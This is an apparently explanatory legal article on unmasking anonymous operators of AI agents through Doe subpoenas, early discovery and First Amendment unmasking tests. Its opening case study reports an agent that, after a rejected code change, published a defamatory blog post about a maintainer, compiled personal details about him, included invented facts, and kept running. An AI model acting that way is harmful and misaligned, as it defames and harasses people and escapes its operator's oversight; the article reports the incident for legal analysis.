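# Doe subpoenas and John Doe injunctions against the anonymous operators of AI agents

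## What is an anonymous AI agent, and what does its victim know?

Doe subpoenas and John Doe injunctions are court orders that help a person take legal action against someone whose name they do not know. "John Doe" is a placeholder for the missing name, and courts, particularly in the United States, have long let plaintiffs begin a case with it. A Doe subpoena requires a third party, such as a website or an internet provider, to hand over records that may identify the unknown person. A John Doe injunction orders that person to do or stop doing something. Plaintiffs have mostly used these procedures against people who concealed their identities with screen names, such as critics, file sharers and hackers.

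People can also conceal their identity by acting through AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can post, send email or execute code without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, instructs it and can stop it. An agent is anonymous when outsiders cannot tell who its operator is. It may still have a name, a portrait and a blog, as the agent in the following case did.

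### The MJ Rathbun incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review changes that outsiders propose on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change meant to make the library faster. Matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code to vouch for it, and this account looked like an agent's, so Shambaugh closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh 2026) describes the closure as routine. Shambaugh had also reserved the task for beginners, and his follow-up, *More Things Have Happened*, explains that he spent longer writing up the problem than he would have spent fixing it because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it.

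On 11 February the agent replied in a comment, "Judge the code, not the coder." The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the comment the next day in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The comment linked to a post of about 1,100 words on the agent's blog, which accused Shambaugh by name of rejecting the code out of prejudice, insecurity and fear for his own value. The agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. It had also searched the web for personal information about him, and Shambaugh found invented details among the real ones. The agent later posted an apology, but it left the attack online and went on proposing changes to other projects.

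About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw across the internet took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account of the dispute. The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article that attributed to Shambaugh quotations made up by an AI tool, and withdrew it after he complained.

By this point Shambaugh knew a good deal about his attacker's behaviour. In *Forensics and More Fallout*, he charted the account's activity on GitHub with a method that Robert Lehmann had sent him. The account had worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. No single person types for 59 hours, so software was doing at least most of the work.

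Shambaugh knew almost nothing about the person responsible. The agent's profile page, *About MJ Rathbun*, describes a "scientific programmer" who hopes to earn cryptocurrency to pay for more computing and has no public social media profiles. The page does not identify a human operator. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog used a reverse image search to trace the profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

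The software did not reveal who the operator was either. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, accepts language models from any company and stores all its data locally, with no central server between the user and the agent. OpenClaw's developers therefore have no central record of who runs which agent. Shambaugh concluded that finding out whose computer the agent was on was "impossible", and asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred.

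About six days after the attack, someone came forward as the operator in an unsigned statement on the agent's own blog, which Shambaugh relays in *The Operator Came Forward*. Access to that blog is decent evidence that the writer controlled the agent, but it doesn't show who they are. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. To keep the agent from leaking the operator's personal data, it had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the operator's other files. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and no one company had a full picture of what the agent was doing. *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, a press account in The Decoder, presents this as the purpose of the switching. Shambaugh's wording leaves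 open whether it was only a side effect, which would matter to anyone trying to show that the operator meant to hide.

The operator said they supervised the agent very little, in messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post went up, and the operator did not explain why.

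### Did the agent act on its own?

The operator denied instructing the agent to attack and denied reading the post beforehand, but between those denials wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", and Shambaugh read the whole statement as a denial. But nobody has questioned the operator under oath, and nobody can while the operator remains unidentified.

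Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction. The blog and the GitHub account already existed, and the agent could operate both through the same command-line tool. It produced posts of around a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have researched and written them, and they contained made-up facts typical of language models. Unlike the agent's posts, the operator's own statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and curly rather than straight apostrophes, which suggests that a person drafted it in a word processor. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it.

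The agent's configuration fits this account too. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which the operator can write and the agent can rewrite. This agent's file contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with an instruction to champion free speech. Shambaugh could not determine how the file became so combative. The spelling mistakes point to the operator, but other lines look machine-written, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the most aggressive ones were added. Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator wrote several of the lines, the agent added others, and the operator was too interested in the uproar to switch the agent off.

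Shambaugh gave 20% to the possibility that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, and nobody can check their story or the SOUL.md file, which they may have made up. They could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and the only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub. They waited six days before offering an apology that Shambaugh thought was half-hearted. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. If that was the operator, profit could have been a motive, but Shambaugh thought unconnected opportunists were more likely to have created it.

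Shambaugh assigned the remaining 5% probability to a human posing as an agent, who wrote the post or manually prompted a chatbot to write it. No agent was known to have made such an attack before. Shambaugh also cited an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

These estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the target. The activity log is his firmest evidence, but it doesn't fully justify the 75% estimate. It makes a human impostor very unlikely but does little to rule out a single instruction in the eighth hour, and Shambaugh later conceded that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. Some of his other evidence is ambiguous. He took the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that no operator was present, but in the explanation he prefers,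 an operator was watching and chose not to intervene.

The odds of each explanation matter less for finding a name than they seem to, because under all three a person opened the accounts or set up the software that did. How far the operator would be liable for a post they never ordered is a separate question.

### What each party could see

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because they use the same networks and accounts and leave much the same traces. Their operators are difficult to identify because different parties hold different pieces of the evidence, and no outsider holds enough of them to trace the harm to the operator.

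Shambaugh could see the agent's public code, comments and blog posts and the time of each, but nothing about the machine that had sent them. GitHub could see more, since a site like this usually has the email address behind an account and the network addresses its user connects from.

How much a network address reveals about an operator depends on which machine it belongs to. If an operator connects to GitHub through a proxy, a server that passes traffic on, GitHub sees the proxy company's address instead of the operator's. The operator of MJ Rathbun did not mention a proxy, at least in the parts of the statement that Shambaugh relayed. It is also unclear where the virtual machine ran. If it ran on a computer at home, the agent's traffic may have carried the operator's own address, but it could also have run on a server rented from a hosting company.

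The model vendors held different information. A model vendor is a company that runs a language model on its servers for agents to call, whether the model is its own or an open one. An agent sends its requests through an API, an interface between programs, and identifies itself with an API key, a secret code that ties each call to a customer account. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor keeps a log of each call for a limited time, including the text sent to the model, the text it returned, the time and the account. The vendor does not see what the agent does with the returned text. The vendor whose model drafted the attack on Shambaugh would therefore have processed all of it, probably without any sign that it had ended up on a public blog. Because the operator rotated between vendors, each would have had records of only some of the agent's calls, and Shambaugh could not tell which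 vendor had which.

Only the operator could see all of this. They had the SOUL.md file, the messages, the API keys and the machine, but they said they hardly looked.

### Why a lawsuit needs a defendant

In a lawsuit, a plaintiff asks a court to decide a claim against a defendant. The plaintiff files a written complaint and must then serve it, which means formally notifying the defendant of the claim in a way the law accepts. Courts require service because a judgment can take away a defendant's money or restrict what they may do, and the defendant should have the chance to answer first. A plaintiff who cannot find the defendant usually cannot serve them, and a court will not keep such a case open indefinitely. Two kinds of order can help in the meantime. A subpoena commands someone, often a person or company with no stake in the dispute, to testify or hand over documents. An injunction commands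 a party to do or not do something, and a judge can grant one before trial if waiting would do too much damage. A court can punish people who disobey either order.

The agent itself cannot be the defendant. It has no legal personality or property, and nobody can serve papers on it in a way a court would recognise. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) list 20 conditions under which nobody can be held to account for what an AI system does. They found 17 of them in OpenClaw, using the attack on Shambaugh as their documented incident. They observe that the agent was the only actor anyone could identify and that its operator remained unidentifiable. In their view, no amount of effort can produce accountability while this arrangement persists.

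"Unidentifiable" may be too strong a word for an operator whom nobody had yet gone to court to identify. In February, Shambaugh had called tracing the agent to a computer impossible. In March, he told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview for an actuarial magazine, that there was no way to track the operator down "without subpoenaing GitHub", then Google, and then whoever came next in the chain. That claim is much narrower and implies that a court order might reveal the operator. Chocron and colleagues go further. They hold that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining company records with legal process, and that the difficulty is doing so for very many incidents at once.

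Shambaugh did not test the matter in court. He told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous, although he had called it defamatory on his blog. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He asked GitHub to keep the account in place as a public record. He had also found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but did not publish them because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive. The operator's name is therefore still not public.

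## How do you sue and subpoena someone whose name you do not know?

In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unknown person, subpoena the companies that may know who that person is, and then add the real name to the complaint. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts, contain no procedure specifically for this. They deal mostly with defendants whose names the plaintiff knows, and judges have adapted them to cover unnamed defendants.

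### The complaint against John Doe

The complaint describes Doe by whatever the plaintiff knows, such as an account name, a network address or the time of an attack. Someone in Shambaugh's position would probably describe Doe as the person who operated the GitHub account crabby-rathbun in February 2026.

The plaintiff also has to choose a court, which is harder without the defendant's name. Federal courts hear claims under federal statutes, including copyright law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Defamation and most fraud claims fall under state law, and a federal court can usually hear them only under its diversity jurisdiction, which requires that no plaintiff share a state of citizenship with any defendant and that more than $75,000 be at stake. A plaintiff cannot say which state an unknown defendant is a citizen of. In *Howell v. Tribune Entertainment*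 (1997), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, concluded that plaintiffs generally cannot sue Does in diversity cases. Some other federal courts allow limited discovery to find out where Doe lives. A hacking victim can therefore get into federal court fairly easily, while a defamation victim may do better in a state court, where the procedure varies.

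### Permission for early discovery

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties demand evidence from each other and from outsiders. Under Rule 26(d)(1), it normally cannot begin until the two sides have conferred, which is impossible when the plaintiff cannot find the defendant. The same rule lets a judge order discovery earlier. *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* (Rao, 2020), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., treats such an order as the only way to get discovery when the defendant is unknown.

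Judges usually ask whether the plaintiff has "good cause", and many still use the test that Jensen (1999), a federal judge in northern California, set out in *Columbia Insurance Company v. Seescandy.com*. Columbia owned the trademarks of See's, a chain of candy shops, and someone using several aliases had registered two web addresses resembling the See's name. Jensen refused a temporary restraining order because it would expire before the company had found anyone to serve. He was willing to consider early discovery if the company met four conditions.

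Columbia had to identify the defendant specifically enough to show that he was a real person or entity who could be sued in federal court. The aliases all seemed to lead to one man in Artesia, California, who had emailed See's about selling it the web addresses. Columbia also had to list its attempts to find him. Its lawyers had called the other telephone numbers and sent the court papers to the postal and email addresses on the registrations. Columbia's claim also had to be strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to throw out a case because the complaint, even if true, describes no legal wrong. Jensen compared this to the probable cause that police need for a warrant. The defendant himself had supplied the best evidence, 31 emails showing that customers confused his sites with the real shop. Finally, Columbia had to say which companies it wanted to question and why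 they were reasonably likely to lead to him. It had not yet done so, and Jensen gave it 14 days.

Later courts have mostly kept these conditions but arranged them differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has considered them alongside a broader test from 2002, under which the need for early discovery must outweigh the prejudice to whoever has to respond. Courts that follow *Arista Records v. Doe 3*, a 2010 decision of the Second Circuit in New York, weigh the strength of the claim, how specific the request is, whether the plaintiff can get the information another way, how much the plaintiff needs it, and how much privacy Doe could expect.

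Judges disagree about how strong the claim must be at this stage. Jensen wanted one that could survive a motion to dismiss. Rao asks for less. In her view, the judge is only deciding whether the plaintiff should get the chance to name someone, so the mere possibility that Doe will defeat the complaint later is no reason to refuse. Judges can still refuse a plaintiff who has no realistic chance of suing Doe successfully. Rao also pointed out that the 2015 amendments replaced "good cause" in Rule 26(b), which sets the general limits on discovery, with a test of relevance and proportionality. She left open whether good cause still applies to Does, and trial courts have mostly kept using it.

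Plaintiffs sometimes lose these motions through carelessness. The Chicago lawyer Evan Brown describes an example in internetcases' *K-Pop companies seek U.S. court’s help to unmask anonymous YouTubers*, a page that collects his summaries of many Doe cases. In *Binbit Argentina v. Does 1-25* (2019), a judge refused the request of a company that accused unknown marketers of tricking people into signing up for its paid services. The company said it had no other practical way to identify the marketers, but did not list anything it had tried. It also had a contract with them and could not explain why the contract did not identify them. The scheme seemed to target Argentina, and its only apparent link to northern California was that the marketers used domain-name companies there.

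The victim of an agent should be able to show that a person exists, since somebody set the agent up. Jurisdiction could be harder, because the operator may live anywhere, and GitHub's being a Californian company would not by itself show that a Californian court has power over the operator.

### What the subpoena can demand

Once the judge agrees, the plaintiff's lawyer can issue a subpoena under Rule 45. The company that receives it can object, usually within 14 days. The company or the account holder can also file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel the subpoena, for example because it demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden.

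The order normally limits the subpoena to facts that identify Doe. In *Wuluvarana v. Does 1-3* (2023), which internetcases also reports, a man believed that scammers had moved his stolen cryptocurrency to accounts at the exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Gemini. He asked for the account holders' social security numbers, transaction logs and correspondence. The federal court in eastern Wisconsin held that these requests went far beyond identifying the defendants and belonged in ordinary discovery, after he had found them. It allowed him to obtain only the account holders' names, street addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses.

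The same order protected the account holders. Each exchange had to send a copy of the subpoena to every affected user as soon as possible, and both exchanges and users had 14 days to object. The exchanges could not release any names during that time, and they had to preserve the records for at least 90 days in case the plaintiff needed to ask the judge to enforce the subpoena. Other courts give users longer. When three South Korean entertainment companies sought to identify the operators of YouTube channels under 28 U.S.C. 1782, a statute that helps people gather evidence for foreign cases, the judge gave the operators 30 days to object.

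The Wisconsin list would often be too short for the victim of an agent. An operator can open an account with a false name and a disposable email address, leaving the IP address they logged in from as the platform's most useful record. The plaintiff should ask for that address expressly and explain how it would help identify Doe. A request for messages as well is likely to fail, because a federal statute bars platforms from giving the content of messages to civil litigants.

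If nobody objects, the company hands over the records when the time is up. Doe may object, sometimes without revealing their name to the plaintiff, but denying the conduct is rarely enough. internetcases' *Tesla awarded sanctions where opposing party cited AI-generated cases in discovery briefing*, another page of Brown's summaries, includes a 2019 case in which an internet subscriber tried to quash a subpoena to Comcast. The subscriber produced a neighbour's letter saying that he and others had used the subscriber's wireless network. The court ruled that this did not matter yet, because the plaintiff was only trying to learn a name. Doe has better prospects when the claim concerns speech, because many courts then require the plaintiff to produce evidence before learning the name.

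Notice may not reach the operator when the account belongs to an agent, because a platform normally sends it to the email address on the account. The MJ Rathbun agent had its own accounts, and its operator reported paying little attention to it, so a notice sent there might reach only the software.

### Why it usually takes two rounds

A first subpoena often doesn't produce a real name. The plaintiff sends it to the platform where the harm appeared and asks for the account details and login addresses. In *Mason Companies, Inc. v. Doe 1* (2007), for example, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin let a company subpoena Google and Amazon to find out who ran a blog under the name "shoemall". The judge briefly explained that the case could not move forward without those records.

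A public register shows which company controls a given network address. If that company is an internet provider, the plaintiff serves a second subpoena on it, asking which customer had the address at the time of the login. The exact time matters because providers often reassign addresses. Brown reports a 2020 hacking case in New Jersey that started at this second stage because the victim's own systems had recorded the intruder's address. The judge allowed a subpoena for only the subscriber's name and street address. In another case he reports, a hacker had moved 330,000 units of the cryptocurrency Tether into an account at the exchange Bittrex. One round was enough there because Bittrex had already identified the account holder and only wanted a court order before telling the victim.

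If the operator uses a rented server or a proxy, the plaintiff needs at least one more round of subpoenas, because the address leads to a hosting or proxy company whose customer may also be hard to identify. Shambaugh expected such a chain. A plaintiff can save time by subpoenaing several companies at once. In *MG Premium v. Does* (2020), the court granted a copyright owner's single motion seeking information from the payment company PayPal, the web-security company Cloudflare and several domain-name registrars.

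### Deadlines

After learning the name, the plaintiff amends the complaint to replace "John Doe" with it and serves the papers on that person. Rule 4(m) (U.S. Reports, *Rules of Civil Procedure*) gives the plaintiff 90 days from filing the original complaint to do this. After that, the judge must either dismiss the case against that defendant or set a new deadline. Two subpoenas, each with a period for objections and perhaps a wait for a ruling, can easily take longer than 90 days, so plaintiffs often ask for an extension. A judge may grant one even while refusing early discovery, as in *Allen v. City of Graham* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, 2021). The plaintiffs there had also sued a city and a sheriff, from whom they could seek the names later through ordinary discovery.

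A dismissal under Rule 4(m) is "without prejudice", so the plaintiff may file the case again, but this doesn't help once the limitation period (the time allowed for bringing a claim) has passed. For defamation, that period is only one year in California, New York and Texas. In a state with a one-year limit, a claim over the MJ Rathbun post of 11 February 2026 would expire in February 2027.

In most federal courts, suing John Doe in time does not stop the limitations period from running against the person later named, though many plaintiffs assume it does. Rule 15(c) lets some amendments "relate back", so that the court treats a new defendant as if the plaintiff had named them in the original complaint. But within the time for service, the new defendant must have had notice of the case and must have known, or had reason to know, that the plaintiff would have sued them "but for a mistake" about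 the proper party's identity.

The Eighth Circuit's *Heglund v. Aitkin County* (2017) shows how a plaintiff can lose a claim by learning the defendant's name too late. Jennifer Heglund, a former police officer in Minnesota, discovered that officials had looked up her driver's licence record hundreds of times. The last claim left in her case concerned one lookup by an unknown member of the Grand Rapids police on 25 March 2010. She and her husband sued hundreds of John and Jane Does about two months before the four-year deadline. The city supplied the officer's name in December 2014, more than eight months after the deadline, and the court dismissed the claim against him. The court reasoned that a plaintiff who writes "John Doe" has made no mistake, because they are accurately saying that they do not know who the defendant is.

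The Eighth Circuit cited decisions from six other federal appeals courts that agreed and one, from the Third Circuit in Philadelphia, that did not. In *Singletary* (2001), the Third Circuit was troubled by the majority rule's effect on people who, for example, were beaten by police officers they cannot name. They may need discovery to learn the names, and because they cannot get it before filing suit, they would have to sue well before the deadline, while someone who knew the names could wait until the last day. *Brief amici curiae of Civil Procedure Scholars* (2022), filed by a group of law professors, made a textual argument urging the Supreme Court to treat the replacement of a "John Doe" placeholder as an amendment that relates back. The Court declined to take the case. Even the Eighth Circuit accepted that there might be good policy reasons to change the rule, but it left that to the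 people who write the rules.

State law sometimes lets a plaintiff name the defendant after the limitation period has ended. Under another part of Rule 15(c), set out in an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, an amendment also relates back if the law that supplies the limitation period allows it. California lets plaintiffs who genuinely do not know a defendant's name sue under a fictitious one and correct it later. For a state-law claim such as defamation, the choice of state can therefore determine whether a plaintiff who takes too long to identify the operator loses the claim.

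The records may disappear before any of these legal deadlines. Comcast, for example, has kept records of which customer had which IP address for only 180 days. A plaintiff who spends that long on the first round of subpoenas may find that the records needed in the second round are gone.

### Getting a name without a full lawsuit

Some states let people ask for evidence before they sue anyone. Under Rule 202 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, a person can ask a judge for permission to question a witness, such as a platform, to investigate a possible claim. The judge must find that the likely benefit outweighs the burden. The Supreme Court of Texas narrowed the rule in *In re Doe* (2014), where a company wanted Google to identify a blogger. The court held that a Texas judge can order such discovery only with jurisdiction over the person the petitioner expects to sue. A petitioner who does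 not know where an AI agent's anonymous operator lives may be unable to show that the judge has jurisdiction.

New York's rule, CPLR 3102(c), allows disclosure "to aid in bringing an action", again only by court order. The petitioner has to show a claim with merit and a real need for the information. In 2009 a Manhattan judge used it to order Google to identify a blogger who had insulted a fashion model. Neither state's route is much easier than a Doe lawsuit, since a judge still examines the claim. The main advantage is that the victim can find out whether the defendant is worth suing before filing a case. The limitation period usually keeps running in the meantime.

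Copyright owners have a much quicker way. Section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, lets them ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires an online service to identify an alleged infringer. They submit a copy of their takedown notice to the service, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that they will use the name only to protect their copyright. TorrentFreak's 2023 article *Twitter/X Might Have a New DMCA Subpoena Controversy On Its Hands* puts the cost at $47 and says that a clerk usually signs the subpoena without a judge reviewing the request.

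That ease invites abuse. The same article describes a man who applied for a subpoena because three Twitter users had posted some of his photographs. His draft demanded their private messages, their gender, every tweet they had ever posted and the identifying numbers of their phones. One of the three was already well known online by her real name. In an earlier case, someone claiming copyright in a few photographs tried to identify MrMoneyBags, a pseudonymous critic of a billionaire. Twitter fought the subpoena in court and won in 2022.

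Section 512(h) has two limits that matter more for agents. It covers only copyright claims, so Shambaugh could not have used it against a blog post for being false, although he might have if the post had copied a photograph he took. It also does not reach every company involved. In *RIAA v. Verizon* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it covers services that store infringing material but not internet providers that merely carry it, and the Eighth Circuit agreed two years later. A victim might therefore get a login address from a platform for $47 and still have to sue to learn which subscriber was using it.

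### Strike 3 and the procedure at scale

Strike 3 Holdings, an adult film company, files more Doe lawsuits than anyone else in the United States. Its investigators monitor BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users can see one another's IP addresses, and record the addresses that share its films. The company therefore doesn't need a subpoena to get the IP addresses. It sues the subscriber behind each one as John Doe, asks the court for early discovery and subpoenas the internet provider. In a 2025 case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it promised to request only the subscriber's true name and address.

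TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025) counted 4,088 of these suits that year, up from 3,932 in 2024, and more than 20,000 since 2017. Strike 3 has filed over half of all copyright suits in the country in recent years. About 68% of the 2025 cases had already closed by the time of the count, typically after a confidential settlement of several thousand dollars. Russell Firm IP's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Suits Nationwide* reports more than a hundred filings in 16 federal districts over three days in April 2026.

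Some judges have tried to stop this. The trial judge in Rao's case called the company a "copyright troll" and its lawsuits a "high-tech shakedown", refused the subpoena and dismissed the complaint. Rao and her colleagues reversed the decision in 2020. They ruled that the films' pornographic content had no bearing on whether the company could identify an infringer, and that the judge could not infer a bad motive just from the number of suits and settlements. They distinguished an earlier case, *AF Holdings v. Does 1-1058*, in which the plaintiff tried to save on filing fees by suing hundreds of people in a district most of them had no apparent connection to. A New Jersey judge also refused Strike 3 early discovery in 2019, partly because the company could have sent takedown notices instead. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *porn company strikes back* reports that a second New Jersey judge overturned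 the refusal.

These cases show that courts will grant subpoenas almost routinely when the request is narrow and the address points to a single subscriber. They are weaker evidence of how courts would treat subpoenas for the operators of AI agents, because Strike 3 picks addresses that it can trace to home connections and sues over copyright, where free-speech objections are rare. Even with these advantages, the company needed from June 2018 to July 2020, including an appeal in Washington, to win the right to seek one name, and few individual victims could afford to litigate for that long.

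### The subscriber may not be the wrongdoer

An internet provider can identify who pays for a connection, but not who was using it. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced illegal downloads to the connection of Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult foster care home where many residents and visitors shared the internet service. The trial court let the company subpoena the provider and question Gonzales under oath, but the company found nothing else that linked him to the downloads. According to Justia's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, upheld the dismissal of the case and an award of legal fees to Gonzales. The court held that his being the subscriber was not enough to reasonably infer that he was the infringer, and that he was not liable for failing to police his connection. The ABA Journal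 quotes the court's concern that such a duty would endanger anyone who shares the internet with a relative or roommate, or who doesn't know how to keep a neighbour out.

Rao did not think this ruling should prevent a plaintiff from getting the subscriber's name. Strike 3 had recorded 22 infringements from one IP address over about a year, which suggested that the infringer had long-term access, and the subscriber was a plausible candidate. If the subpoena revealed that the address belonged to a coffee shop or a library, the claim against the subscriber might then fail. A plaintiff can therefore be entitled to a subscriber's name without having enough evidence to sue that subscriber. According to TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker*, nearly all rights holders other than Strike 3 gave up on such suits after the ruling that an address alone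 is insufficient.

This inference can fail at more points when an agent is involved. A network address may lead to a rented server, the server to a customer account, and the account to the owner of a payment card. An employee, a flatmate or a thief could have been using any of them. The plaintiff would want further evidence connecting the named person to the agent, such as its configuration files on their computer.

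A 2026 dispute shows how much a plaintiff may try to infer from one IP address. In March, Strike 3 sued the unknown subscriber of a home AT&T connection in California. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi allowed a subpoena in April, on condition that the subscriber's name stay out of the public record, and warned that an IP address does not identify an infringer. According to Van der Sar's *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific ‘John Doe’ Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive*, Strike 3 then looked up the subscriber and concluded from his LinkedIn profile that he was an executive at Reality Labs, the division of Meta that makes virtual-reality headsets.

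Strike 3 was already suing Meta for up to $446 million, alleging that the company had downloaded its films to train AI models. Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that the judge refused to dismiss that case in June because the allegations were enough to infer a "coordinated effort" to gather data. Strike 3 now asked her to link the two cases. It had first recorded infringement at the executive's home on 20 March 2025, a few hours after it emailed Meta's lawyers about downloads from the company's own IP addresses, and it suggested that Meta had moved the activity there to avoid detection. It had also logged nearly 20,000 files on the home connection, which it considered too many for one busy person.

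Meta replied that Strike 3 was assuming that the subscriber had done everything on his connection and that he had done it for his employer. Meta also said the theory contradicted Strike 3's own complaint, which alleged that Meta had used outside addresses since 2018 and kept using corporate ones long after the email. The timing is suggestive, but it is one coincidence, and a large collection of television shows, films, software, books and pornography fits a private hobby at least as well as work for an employer.

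The judge declined to link the cases for now because Strike 3 did not yet have permission to disclose the man's identity. DeMarchi gave that permission on 15 October. After Meta learned his name, it said he had left the company before the alleged downloads, according to Van der Sar in *Meta Employees ‘Interacted’ With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows*. Strike 3 answered that it had traced his infringement to several years before he left, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that it first recorded infringement at his address in March 2025. Strike 3 had not filed a new motion by the time of the report, and no court has decided whether he downloaded the films or, if he did, for whom.

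## When do courts protect an anonymous defendant's name?

American courts often demand more evidence before unmasking a defendant sued over speech, such as a blog post, because the First Amendment protects a right to speak anonymously. Strike 3's copyright suits rarely raise that issue.

### The right to speak anonymously

The leading case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 because state law required her name and address on them. The Supreme Court struck the law down. According to *John Doe Subpoenas* (Gleicher, 2008), a Yale Law Journal article, the Court protected anonymity because it shields people with unpopular views from the majority and because leaving out a name is part of an author's decision about what to publish.

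The right has limits, and anonymous speakers are still liable for defamation. But a judge must decide early in the case whether to lift the anonymity, when neither side has had much chance to gather evidence. As Gleicher points out, a mistake in either direction is harmful. Exposed speakers may suffer reprisals even if the plaintiff then drops the suit, while a refusal leaves the plaintiff with nobody to sue. Doe may also never hear about the subpoena, in which case nobody argues against it.

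### The main unmasking tests

The Supreme Court has never decided how much a plaintiff must show to learn an anonymous defendant's name, so lower courts have written their own tests. Gleicher counted at least seven in the nine years before 2008. The tests differ mainly in how much evidence the plaintiff needs and whether the judge then weighs the two sides' interests.

A New Jersey appeals court set out the most protective of the well-known tests in *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3* (2001). Dendrite, which sold software to drug companies, wanted to identify someone who had criticised its accounting on a Yahoo message board. Under the test, the plaintiff must try to notify Doe, for example by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a reply. The plaintiff must also quote the exact statements at issue and present a prima facie case, which means enough evidence on each element of the claim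 to win if nobody answers it. If the plaintiff meets these requirements, the judge still weighs Doe's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the messages had harmed it.

The Delaware Supreme Court simplified this in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). An anonymous commenter had suggested that Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, was paranoid and in mental decline. The trial judge had required only that Cahill be suing in good faith. The Supreme Court thought that was too easy to satisfy, so it required notice to Doe and enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, in which a judge decides whether a claim has enough support to go to trial. Cahill did not need evidence that he could get only by knowing the commenter's name, such as evidence of what the commenter believed when writing. The court also dropped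 the separate weighing of interests, because it thought the evidence requirement already protected speakers. Cahill lost because reasonable readers would have taken the comments as opinion.

In *Highfields v. Doe* (2005), an investment fund sued an anonymous person, mainly under trademark law, for posting sarcastic messages about a company it had invested in under a screen name almost identical to the fund's own. The federal court in northern California first required real evidence of a wrong that had caused harm. If the fund had produced it, the judge would have weighed the harm of disclosure to Doe against the harm of secrecy to the fund. The fund failed because readers would have recognised the messages as mockery.

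The Ninth Circuit said in *In re Anonymous Online Speakers* (2011) that the nature of the speech should determine the standard, but it did not choose among these tests. Political and religious speech gets the most protection, and commercial speech gets less. Quixtar, a direct-selling company, had accused a rival of running an anonymous smear campaign to lure away its sellers. The trial judge applied *Cahill* and ordered a witness to identify some of the speakers. The Ninth Circuit thought *Cahill* too demanding for a commercial dispute but left the order in place.

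| Test | Evidence the plaintiff needs | Does the judge also weigh interests? | Courts that use it or a close variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dendrite* | A prima facie case | Yes | State courts in New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Indiana and New Hampshire |
| *Cahill* | Enough to survive summary judgment, except on facts the plaintiff cannot know yet | No | State courts in Delaware and Texas; the local courts of Washington, D.C. |
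| *Highfields* | Real evidence of a wrong that caused harm | Yes | Federal trial courts in California |
| *Anonymous Online Speakers* | Depends on the kind of speech | Depends on the test chosen | Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which often then apply *Highfields* |

Some states don't fit any of these rows. California state courts require a prima facie case but not *Dendrite*'s weighing, while Arizona courts require both that weighing and the evidence *Cahill* calls for. Courts in Illinois and Michigan mostly examine whether the complaint is legally sound.

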